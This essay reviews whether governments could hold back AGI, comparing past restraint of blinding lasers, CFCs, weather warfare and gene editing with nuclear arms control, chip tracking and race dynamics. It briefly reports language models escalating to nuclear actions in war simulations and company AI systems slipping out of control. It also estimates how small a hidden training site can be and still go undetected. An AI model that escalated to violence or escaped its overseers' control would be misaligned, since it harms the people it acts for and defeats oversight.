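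Human Rights Watch campaigned against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but it renounced these weapons in September 1995 and cancelled the Army's weapon that autumn. On 13 October, governments adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of such lasers. It took effect in 1998.

As Lamberth and Scharre explain, the protocol defines the forbidden weapon by its purpose and sets no limit on a laser's power. The negotiators therefore did not have to predict how the technology would develop. But a laser that blinds someone by accident remains legal. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which may partly get round the ban. American troops used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq, and in 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding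 some Filipino sailors. No army has openly used a weapon designed to blind people permanently.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and from the 1930s manufacturers put them in refrigerators, then in spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Producers called this speculative. Public alarm led the United States to ban most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing and European governments protected their manufacturers.

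In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would support international limits. It had been looking for substitutes and would be better off if its competitors had to switch too. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole came two weeks later, so the signatories acted on a strong theory and incomplete evidence.

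The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later amendments provided money for poorer countries to switch. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Because CFCs can be measured in the atmosphere, the cheating was detected without inspectors having to find the factories first.

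### Weather as a weapon

Starting in March 1967, the US Air Force secretly flew 2,602 missions over Laos and Vietnam to seed clouds with particles that encourage rain, aiming to wash out the trails used to supply North Vietnamese troops. American officials estimated that rainfall rose by up to 30 per cent in places, but they could never show how much would have fallen anyway.

*The New York Times* described the American rainmaking programme over Indochina on 3 July 1972, and the flights ended two days later. Senators held hearings and asked for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts in 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. It prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and the negotiators took "widespread" to mean an area of several hundred square kilometres.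 A small rainmaking operation might therefore be legal.

Dozens of countries still seed clouds for farming or to fill reservoirs. Sandberg points out that nobody has yet made weather modification militarily useful, so governments have not been strongly tempted to break the convention.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American scientists considered the idea in 1941, before they knew whether an atomic bomb would work, and the US Army tested radioactive munitions in Utah from 1949 to 1952. The Soviet Union ran its own tests in the 1950s, and Britain also considered such weapons.

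Radiological weapons had serious practical problems. Material radioactive enough to hurt an enemy quickly was also dangerous to the people who loaded it, and much of it decayed within months, so armies could not stockpile it. Producing it also took up reactors that governments wanted for making plutonium. By the mid-1950s both superpowers had plenty of nuclear bombs and had largely lost interest in radiological weapons.

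In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft treaty banning radiological weapons, but it failed. Some countries wanted it to prohibit attacks on nuclear power stations as well, while others saw little point in banning a weapon that nobody had. Iraq tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and then dropped the project. Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon may count as a radiological weapon. A slide shown on Russian television in 2015 described its purpose as making coastal areas uninhabitable, though it would do this with a nuclear explosion.

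### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had used 277 eggs to produce one lamb, so an attempt with humans would probably have meant many miscarriages and sick babies. Eleven months later a group of European countries signed a ban on cloning human beings. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001, but the United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research. The United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning may be technically possible, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person.

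Germline editing changes genes in an embryo, sperm or egg, so that later generations inherit the change. Several European countries had banned it by the 1990s, when it was barely feasible. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it cheap after 2012, and Chinese scientists first edited human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. The fathers in his study had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to stop them passing it on, so the edit was medically unnecessary. Several American scientists had known about his plans and had not made them public. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court found that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since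 made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

Grace sees human genetic engineering as a valuable technology that countries have avoided without explicit coordination, even though it could make them more competitive. This slightly understates the coordination, since many European countries were bound by the same 1997 convention, but there has never been a worldwide treaty. About 75 countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. These bans are under more pressure than those on cloning. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe.

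### The cases compared

The times below run from the first serious warning, proposal or exposure, except where the table states otherwise.

| Case | Did it exist? | Who wanted it? | What stopped it? | Did a treaty do the work? | How long did it take? | Has restraint held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes, close to mass production | Some American and Chinese weapons developers | Campaigners, the Red Cross, modest military value | Largely, though the Pentagon gave way first | 9 years to the protocol | Mostly, but dazzlers are legal |
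| CFCs | Yes, in use worldwide | Industry and consumers | Scientists' warnings, substitutes, trade rules | Yes | 13 years to the treaty, 22 to the end of most production in rich countries | Yes, after one large breach |
| Weather modification as a weapon | Yes, in a crude form | The American military | Press exposure, doubtful results | Partly: the flights had already ended | 5 years to the treaty | Yes, with little temptation |
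| Radiological weapons | Yes, in tests | American and Soviet militaries, later Iraq's | Practical problems, better alternatives | No: the talks failed | About 13 years from first study to loss of interest | Yes, with Poseidon a doubtful case |
| Human cloning | Only in animals | Very few people | Danger to babies, revulsion, national laws | Only within Europe | 11 months to the European ban | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
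| Germline editing | Yes | A few scientists and some parents | National laws, scientists' disapproval | Only within Europe | Some bans came before the tool | No: three children by 2019, none confirmed since |

CFCs are the only case in which a treaty ended a technology in everyday use. In most of the other cases, the technology's supporters had lost the domestic debate or found something better before any treaty took effect.

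### When arms control succeeds

CNAS explains the record of arms control by how much states want a limit and whether they can make one work. A state weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes, the harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order. A limit appeals to a state that wants to deny a weapon to its enemies more than it wants to keep the weapon for itself.

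Whether a limit is feasible depends on four things.

- **Clarity.** Everyone has to know what the limit forbids. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule about which targets a bomber may hit.
- **Ability to comply.** Early rules required submarines to surface and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking it. Germany initially tried to follow them in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.
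- **Ability to verify.** Governments can use inspectors, satellites or spies, as long as they learn enough to trust one another.
- **Number of states.** A treaty that needs two signatures is easier to get than one that needs fifty.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts blinding lasers among the successes of arms control and also stresses clear lines. It adds that nobody can force a state to obey an arms control agreement, so compliance depends mainly on reciprocity.

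CNAS built its account partly on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both found that a weapon's effectiveness matters most. Crootof adds that states resist banning a weapon when it is the only way to achieve some goal. This explains many of the cases in the table. Armies could shoot enemy soldiers instead of blinding them, and governments with nuclear bombs did not need radioactive dust. Couples with fertility problems had other treatments, and refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, though this took several years.

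CNAS's questions about feasibility explain less. The convention on weather modification is vague about what it forbids and has no inspectors, yet it has held. States gave up radiological weapons without any agreement. When hardly anyone wants a weapon, a badly designed limit works as well as a good one. Feasibility starts to matter when people value what they are giving up, as they did with CFCs. The CFC treaty had a great advantage because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and instruments could detect them in the air.

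Successes alone cannot test the theory, since the failures might share the same features. But limits on weapons that militaries value do seem to fail. Two popes condemned the crossbow, in 1097 and 1139, yet armies all over Europe were using it by the end of the twelfth century. Britain and Germany began the Second World War trying not to bomb each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint collapsed within weeks.

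One weakness of the theory is that nobody can measure exactly how much a government valued a weapon. Inferring the value from the outcome would be circular, because any weapon a government gave up would count as one it had not wanted. Lamberth and Scharre also note that states often misjudge a new weapon, as they did with gas before 1914. A fair test has to use what people thought and spent before the decision.

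### Did anyone want what they gave up?

Skeptics say that governments renounce only technologies they have little use for, so past renunciations are almost no evidence about restraining AGI. Sandberg makes a similar point about human cloning, which he thinks has stayed rare simply because demand is very low.

In a LessWrong discussion, one user posted a quick list of things that governments had banned before anyone did them, including nuclear weapons on the seabed, military bases on the moon, orbital missiles and, with some doubt, blinding lasers. Another user replied that generals had never wanted nuclear missiles in orbit, because satellites are easy to see and shoot down while submarines can hide close to their targets. In this view, the treaties only confirmed a decision that armies had already made. The second user also saw no point in blinding lasers when soldiers have guns. The first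 user answered that the lasers had been ready to use and that low orbits did have military advantages, but agreed that a serious study might find no precedent for an early ban on AGI.

The critic and the list's compiler were partly talking about different weapons. The critic meant missiles stationed on satellites, whereas the compiler meant missiles that enter orbit briefly and come down before completing a circuit. These can approach from an unexpected direction, and the Soviet Union deployed 18 of them from 1969, hoping to avoid American radar that faced north. The compiler was therefore wrong to list them as banned before anyone had deployed them. The unratified SALT II agreement of 1979 prohibited them, and the Soviet Union had removed them by 1983.

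The apparent restraint on orbital missiles came after they had lost much of their value. By then American satellites could detect their launch, and Soviet submarines could also attack from unexpected directions. China, which never accepted the SALT limits, tested a similar system in 2021, when it had reason to worry about American missile defences. This history supports the critic, since interest in orbital missiles rose and fell mainly with their usefulness.

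Blinding lasers are a better example for anyone compiling cases of successful restraint. Two governments had spent money on them, and British forces in the 1991 Gulf War wore protective goggles because their commanders thought Iraq had some. The Pentagon had objected to a ban, which it probably would not have done if the weapon were worthless. But the ban protected its own pilots, and it expected to keep every other use of lasers, so giving up a useful weapon was only a small loss.

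Grace answers the skeptics differently, counting misaligned superintelligence among the useless machines that nobody has reason to build. Low demand should therefore restrain it, provided that builders understand what they are building. Skeptics can reply that generals knew radioactive dust was a disappointing weapon, whereas AI companies expect their most advanced systems to be enormously profitable.

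### The technologies nobody remembers

Maas argues that people, including the skeptics, underestimate how often restraint happens. Failed arms control is memorable because everyone can see the weapons that resulted. An abandoned technology leaves only a few documents in an archive, and some governments may have dropped projects without leaving any public record.

Maas thinks people also misread the cases they do know about. Once a state gives up a technology for reasons of risk, cost or conscience, nobody spends the money that might have made it work. Later observers then tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. For example, a radiological weapon with 50 years of development might have been much better than the one the Army tested in Utah. Maas acknowledges that real reasons are hard to establish and that some technologies really were dead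 ends or redundant. He concludes only that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, and that the features that helped past restraint seem weak or absent in AI.

He is probably right that the record is incomplete, but it omits violations as well as successful restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention looked more successful than it was until defectors described the Soviet germ weapons programme. An orbital missile would also be hard to identify before launch, as the compiler on LessWrong pointed out, so some countries may have more of them than outsiders know.

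A forgotten project may be a case where a government resisted a real temptation, or one where engineers sensibly stopped work on a bad idea. Maas's 160 candidates are a good place to start looking, but each has to be investigated before it can count as an example of restraint.

Even well-documented restraint may only delay a technology. Sandberg discusses Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows. The modern cases cannot refute this, because none is much more than 70 years old. Sandberg adds that no ban he examined was watertight, and that bans usually fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and strongly desired.

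### Which cases survive the objection

Human cloning and radiological weapons are weak examples of successful restraint, because few people wanted to clone humans and radiological weapons performed badly. Weather modification is a somewhat better example. The Air Force wanted it enough to fly missions for five years, but had little proof that they worked. Blinding lasers are a stronger example because restraint came just as production was starting, though the armies that accepted the ban had plenty of other weapons.

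Governments ended production of CFCs even though the chemicals were worth a great deal to the companies that made them and the billions of people who used them. They agreed to the first cuts before industry had replacements ready for many uses. This was possible because the damage fell on everyone, including the producers' own countries, and because the Montreal Protocol made staying out more expensive than joining. DuPont could also expect to profit from the substitutes, and no government saw a rival's use of CFCs as a threat to its survival.

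The other strong candidates come from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, against a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. It also estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives. Scientists' norms did much to restrain both. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Medical regulators expect blame if a trial goes wrong and little credit if it goes well, so they have strong reasons to be cautious.

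The main doubt, which AI Impacts itself raises, is who would have received these benefits. A vaccine maker would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing a month early, however much the world would have gained. Nuclear power is the strongest example of the three because power companies could have kept some of the savings. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum, and Germany shut its last ones in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions have cost some countries billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, though many people would dispute whether the caution was wise.

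A ban on AGI would have to come earlier than most of these restraints did. Companies had been selling CFCs for four decades before Molina and Rowland's warning, and reactors were running in many countries before the accidents that turned voters against them. Governments banned blinding lasers early, but those weapons had only modest value. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible cases of people acting at least a decade ahead of a new danger, without feedback on whether their efforts were working, and found no clear example. Its researcher spent only about half an hour on each, so clear examples may still exist.

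Of the cases in the table, germline editing comes closest to being an early ban on a technology that people might badly want. Governments prohibited it before anyone could do it well, and many parents would pay to spare their children a serious disease. It is also the only case in which a single scientist with a modest laboratory broke the ban, six years after the invention of the tool that made such editing easy.

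## How closely does AGI resemble the technologies in these cases?

AGI might bring its developers money and power, and it might destroy them. None of the earlier technologies had all three features. CFCs were commercially valuable, but armies did not seek them, and nuclear weapons gave their owners enormous power but had no consumer market. Anyone who forecasts from these cases therefore has to decide which similarities matter.

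The table compares AGI with earlier technologies on six features that come up repeatedly in the debate. The last column shows how each feature affects the chance that governments will hold AGI back.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Restrained technologies | AGI | Effect on the chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | None as weapons, though reactors sell power | None as weapons, though the same equipment makes medicines | Large for CFCs, small for most others | Potentially enormous | Lowers it |
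| Military value | Very high | Low for countries with nuclear weapons | Low or modest | High, possibly decisive | Lowers it |
| Ease of detection | Good for plants and missiles, poor for stored warheads | Poor | Good for CFCs, poor for edited embryos | Good for large data centres, poor for small ones | Mixed, and getting worse |
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | A few large manufacturers, for CFCs | Advanced chips | Raises it for now |
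| Danger visible before disaster | Yes, after Hiroshima | Partly, through accidents | Yes for CFCs and cloning | Disputed | Lowers it, unless small accidents give warning |
| Harm to the builder | Mainly through retaliation | Through accidents | Yes for CFCs | Yes, if misaligned | Raises it, if leaders believe it |

### Commercial and military value

Nuclear arms treaties did not take any product off the market. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison to warn that AI companies may give less weight to the national interest than the governments that built the bomb. Companies can also lobby against limits, and a ban on AGI would have to bind every firm with enough chips to build it.

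Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people can have most of AGI's benefits without the danger. In a 2024 post, *The Hopium Wars*, he proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as safer driving or better medicine. They would not build AGI until somebody could show that it was controllable.

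If AGI were restrained, tool AI would replace it as substitute chemicals replaced CFCs, but less completely. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold, whereas much of the money in AGI would come from work that tools can't do without a person in charge. Tegmark writes that AGI currently adds little to what tool AI will deliver, which is hard to believe of a system that could do nearly all intellectual work. His argument from risk is stronger. He thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, which can be true even if AGI is extremely valuable.

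AI also differs from the bomb in how its military value grows. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude bomb transforms its position. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, where better versions are more useful. A country slightly behind in AI is not defenceless, so it can accept a limit with less risk. But there is no obvious place to set the limit, and every small improvement is tempting. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven.

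James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that even AGI would let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that an attacker could not rehearse such a strike, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, a country could survive coming second in the race to AGI, and governments have less reason to race than Shulman and Armstrong feared. But Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly believed the programme could produce a decisive weapon.

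### What an inspector can measure

Inspectors can tell uranium for power stations from uranium for bombs by measuring it. Chips carry no physical trace of what they have computed, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), so examining a chip would not show whether it had been used to train a forbidden model or to translate manuals.

Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are studying the internal workings of AI systems to learn how they function, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

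In this respect a data centre is more like a vaccine plant than a uranium plant, which favours the pessimists. A cap on all large training runs would spare inspectors from judging anyone's intentions, but they would still have to tell training from the everyday running of finished models, which uses the same chips.

### Uranium and chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training an AI system to enriching uranium. Both depend on something difficult to produce and take place at large sites that outsiders can detect.

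More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and the rest is mostly uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb.

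Uranium is traceable mainly because it is radioactive. Inspectors can weigh it, measure its enrichment and wipe surfaces for particles too small to see. In 2003 they found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which the government blamed on contaminated imported equipment. Scher and colleagues report that nuclear inspectors also rely on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide. Border guards can use radiation detectors to look for smuggled nuclear material. They have no comparable tool for detecting chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

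Chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. An international body could therefore count new chips at the factory and follow each one to a monitored data centre. Governments track weapons-grade uranium in a similar way, a parallel that McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs also draws.

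Chips already in use are harder to follow. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it.

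The table adds a rough calculation of how long a hidden site would take to train a model, assuming that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed.

| H100s at the site | What outsiders could see | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
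| 10,000 | Unusual cooling equipment | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre shipping container | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Proposed caps on training range from 10²⁴ operations, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the strictest cap in three days but would need eight years to exceed the loosest, by which time someone might have revealed the site.

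A cap has to fall as training methods improve, because a dangerous system then needs fewer operations. Suppose the number needed drops to a third every year, roughly the pace Epoch AI has estimated for language models. A system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about four years, and the 10,000-chip site that needed eight years to train it could do so in a month. After a little over six years, it would take 10²⁴ operations and three days. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, since fewer people would have the chips to test new ideas, but existing methods would remain available. Methods for training across several locations would also let a cheat spread the chips among ordinary buildings.

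Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controls on new chips would still work fairly well if training became cheaper, but that searches for hidden chips would not. Their estimate of the smallest detectable site comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies might do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

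Uranium enrichment had a milder version of this problem. Centrifuges use a few per cent of the electricity that the first large plants at Oak Ridge needed, and by 2009 Iran was building a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow. More efficient enrichment made cheating easier, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had feared, but a bomb still needs many kilograms of material that inspectors can recognise. Hatz notes that releasing a finished AI model, which others can copy, has no direct nuclear parallel. Chip controls therefore have to work before training ends.

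Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison with uranium is misleading even now. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and expect Chinese companies to match the present leaders eventually. This is good evidence that one group of countries cannot lock another out indefinitely. It matters less for an agreement that included China, since China's government would then also be trying to stop the smuggling. The chip bottleneck supports the optimists' case, but it will probably not last, whereas uranium's scarcity has lasted for 80 years.

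### The "suicide race"

Tegmark's post criticizes a strategy that its supporters call the entente, in which democracies move quickly to get a lead in powerful AI, deny rivals chips and then offer to share the benefits. He expects China to race in response, leading both sides to neglect safety. He also thinks that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If so, whoever builds it first will lose control of it. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

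Suppose AGI that stays under control is worth *W* to the country that builds it first and *L* to the other, with *W* larger than *L*. Suppose also that the first AGI escapes control with probability *p*, causing harm *D* to each country.

- Coming first is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.
- Coming second is worth (1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*.
- The advantage of coming first is therefore (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*).

A disaster would harm both countries whichever one finishes, so its cost cancels out when a government compares winning the race with losing it. At a 90 per cent risk, the advantage of winning shrinks to a tenth of its full value, but it disappears only if disaster is certain. A government that is sure its rival will finish therefore still has some reason to finish first. But if both stop, each avoids the expected loss *pD*, which may be far larger than anything it could win. "Suicide race" accurately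 describes the outcome when the risk is high, but, as in Carlsmith's example, avoiding the race still depends on each country trusting the other to stop. One reader of Tegmark's post similarly argued that the winning move is agreement, not simply refusing to play.

His argument also depends on the risk being high. He cites the slow progress of alignment research, which his group has worked on since 2017, as evidence, and he challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He acknowledges that supporters of the entente, such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, take loss of control seriously but expect to avoid it. Past cases can't settle who is right, because no builder of an earlier weapon had to worry that it might pursue its own goals.

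### Would governments believe it in time?

Pessimists reply that governments will not believe the danger until it is too late. The nuclear arms race was dangerous in 1946 too, and photographs of Hiroshima did not stop it. Several writers covered in Hatz's review say that AI lacks a consensus about its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima, and that this is an obstacle to copying nuclear institutions.

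Some evidence of danger is visible. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they chose violent or nuclear actions. More recently, real systems have caused alarm. On 28 July 2026, after months of cybersecurity scares, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message after their own systems had slipped out of control. Such incidents may persuade a government that AI can misbehave, but containing one can also reassure it that the next will be manageable.

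Governments may also learn about the power of AGI before they learn about its danger. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "valley", a middle stage at which the American government is aware enough of AGI that it could make safety worse. A government that sees AGI only as a decisive weapon will want it sooner. Mueller gives a reason to expect governments to see the power first. Companies attract investment by advertising how powerful AGI will be, and officials have fairly little influence over what people believe about it.

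Even leaders who take the risk of losing control of AGI seriously may be more afraid of domination by a rival. A commenter on Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement is whether loss of control is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. A government that put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent and the chance of domination by a rival much higher might well race to build AGI.

Tegmark's proposal requires less faith in leaders. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and to make developers prove that their systems meet them. Regulators expect the risk of a jet engine failing to be below 0.0001 per cent per hour. A developer that could not offer a comparable figure for AGI could not sell it, even if officials were not convinced that disaster was likely. Drug regulators work this way, but a government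 that saw AGI as key to its military survival would be tempted to exempt its leading company.

The case for restraint therefore depends on how quickly belief spreads compared with how quickly the technology advances. With CFCs, governments had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty. Advocates of a slowdown want to gain similar time for AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", so that progress AI might otherwise make in one year would take many years, perhaps a decade.

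### What arms control specialists say

The RAND collection's editors report that its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest explanation. They first consider whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Outsiders usually can with warships. This is harder with nuclear technology, but the relevant sites are few and separate from everything else, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft. AI's military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart, and AI is present throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who saw enough to catch cheating would also see military and commercial secrets, and a government would rather compete than let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and conclude that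 proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed.

One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or digital markers in weapons. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent for making technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed both in much the same way. For reasons unrelated to arms control, they later put the missiles in underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish.

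A cartel could help with AI in weapons, but it would do little about misaligned AGI, which a company might build for entirely civilian purposes. This difference also weakens the argument against a halt, because someone enforcing a cap on all large training runs would not need to separate military from civilian projects. Secrecy would still be a problem, since inspectors would have to enter data centres where companies and governments keep sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe make a strong case on this point, and the Baruch Plan ran into a similar problem.

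Other specialists doubt the nuclear model for different reasons. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and think that pursuing an IAEA for AI wastes time. They mainly want to make ordinary AI safe and useful, and a ban on development would be excessive for that purpose. Fujimoto and Benz think arms control has reduced catastrophic risks but isn't ready for advanced AI, which changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They would start with measures that build confidence through openness, as the superpowers did in the Cold War.

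Some writers on AI governance disagree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. The 2026 article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with existing technology if they gave auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. Vaynman and Volpe would probably agree that this could work technically, but they doubt that a great power would allow it. How much secrecy a government will give up depends on how much danger it sees.

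### How little a handful of cases can settle

Nuclear history shows the risk of forecasting from a few examples. In the early 1960s the American Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He also expected the cost to fall, perhaps to a fifth, and many more countries to follow. Only four of the eight ever built a bomb, two of them after 1973. McNamara's reasoning was sensible, but he could not know how alliances and treaties would change what countries wanted.

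The past case most like a halt on AGI is perhaps the proposal not to develop the hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon that can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1949, before anyone had built one, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the American government against an all-out effort to do so. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. President Truman feared that the Soviet Union would build it anyway, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to continue. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had its own within a few years.

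Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, can turn such cases into a probability. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* similar cases, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases, so two failures in a row do not imply that success is impossible. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and equally relevant, which these are not. The figures below illustrate how much the choice of cases matters and are not forecasts for AGI.

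| Reference class | Cases | Restraint held | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers forgoing a weapon they thought decisive before anyone had built it, counted by weapon: the atomic and hydrogen bombs | 2 | 0 | 1/4 = 25% |
| The same class, counted by country: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for the atomic bomb, the first and last again for the hydrogen bomb | 5 | 0 | 1/7 = 14% |
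| Blinding lasers, CFCs, weather modification as a weapon, radiological weapons, human cloning and germline editing | 6 | 5 | 6/8 = 75% |
| Those six, plus five failures: the atomic and hydrogen bombs, Soviet germ weapons, crossbows and the bombing of cities | 11 | 5 | 6/13 = 46% |

The answers range from 14 to 75 per cent, although little of the history behind them is disputed. The first two rows contain the same events and differ only in what counts as a case. The third row looks encouraging because people compile lists of restrained technologies to show that restraint happens, so they leave out most of the failures. If all 160 or so of Maas's candidates counted as successes and no failures were added, the rule would give 99 per cent.

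A pessimist will choose the first class because AGI may be a decisive weapon, and an optimist the third because ordinary pressures for restraint also apply to AGI. Both choices are reasonable, but each leaves out something important. The atomic and hydrogen bombs posed no risk of escaping their builders' control, and refrigerators gave no country reason to fear conquest by a rival. If the class includes only decisive weapons that might also turn on their builders, it contains no cases, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2, as it does whenever there is no evidence.

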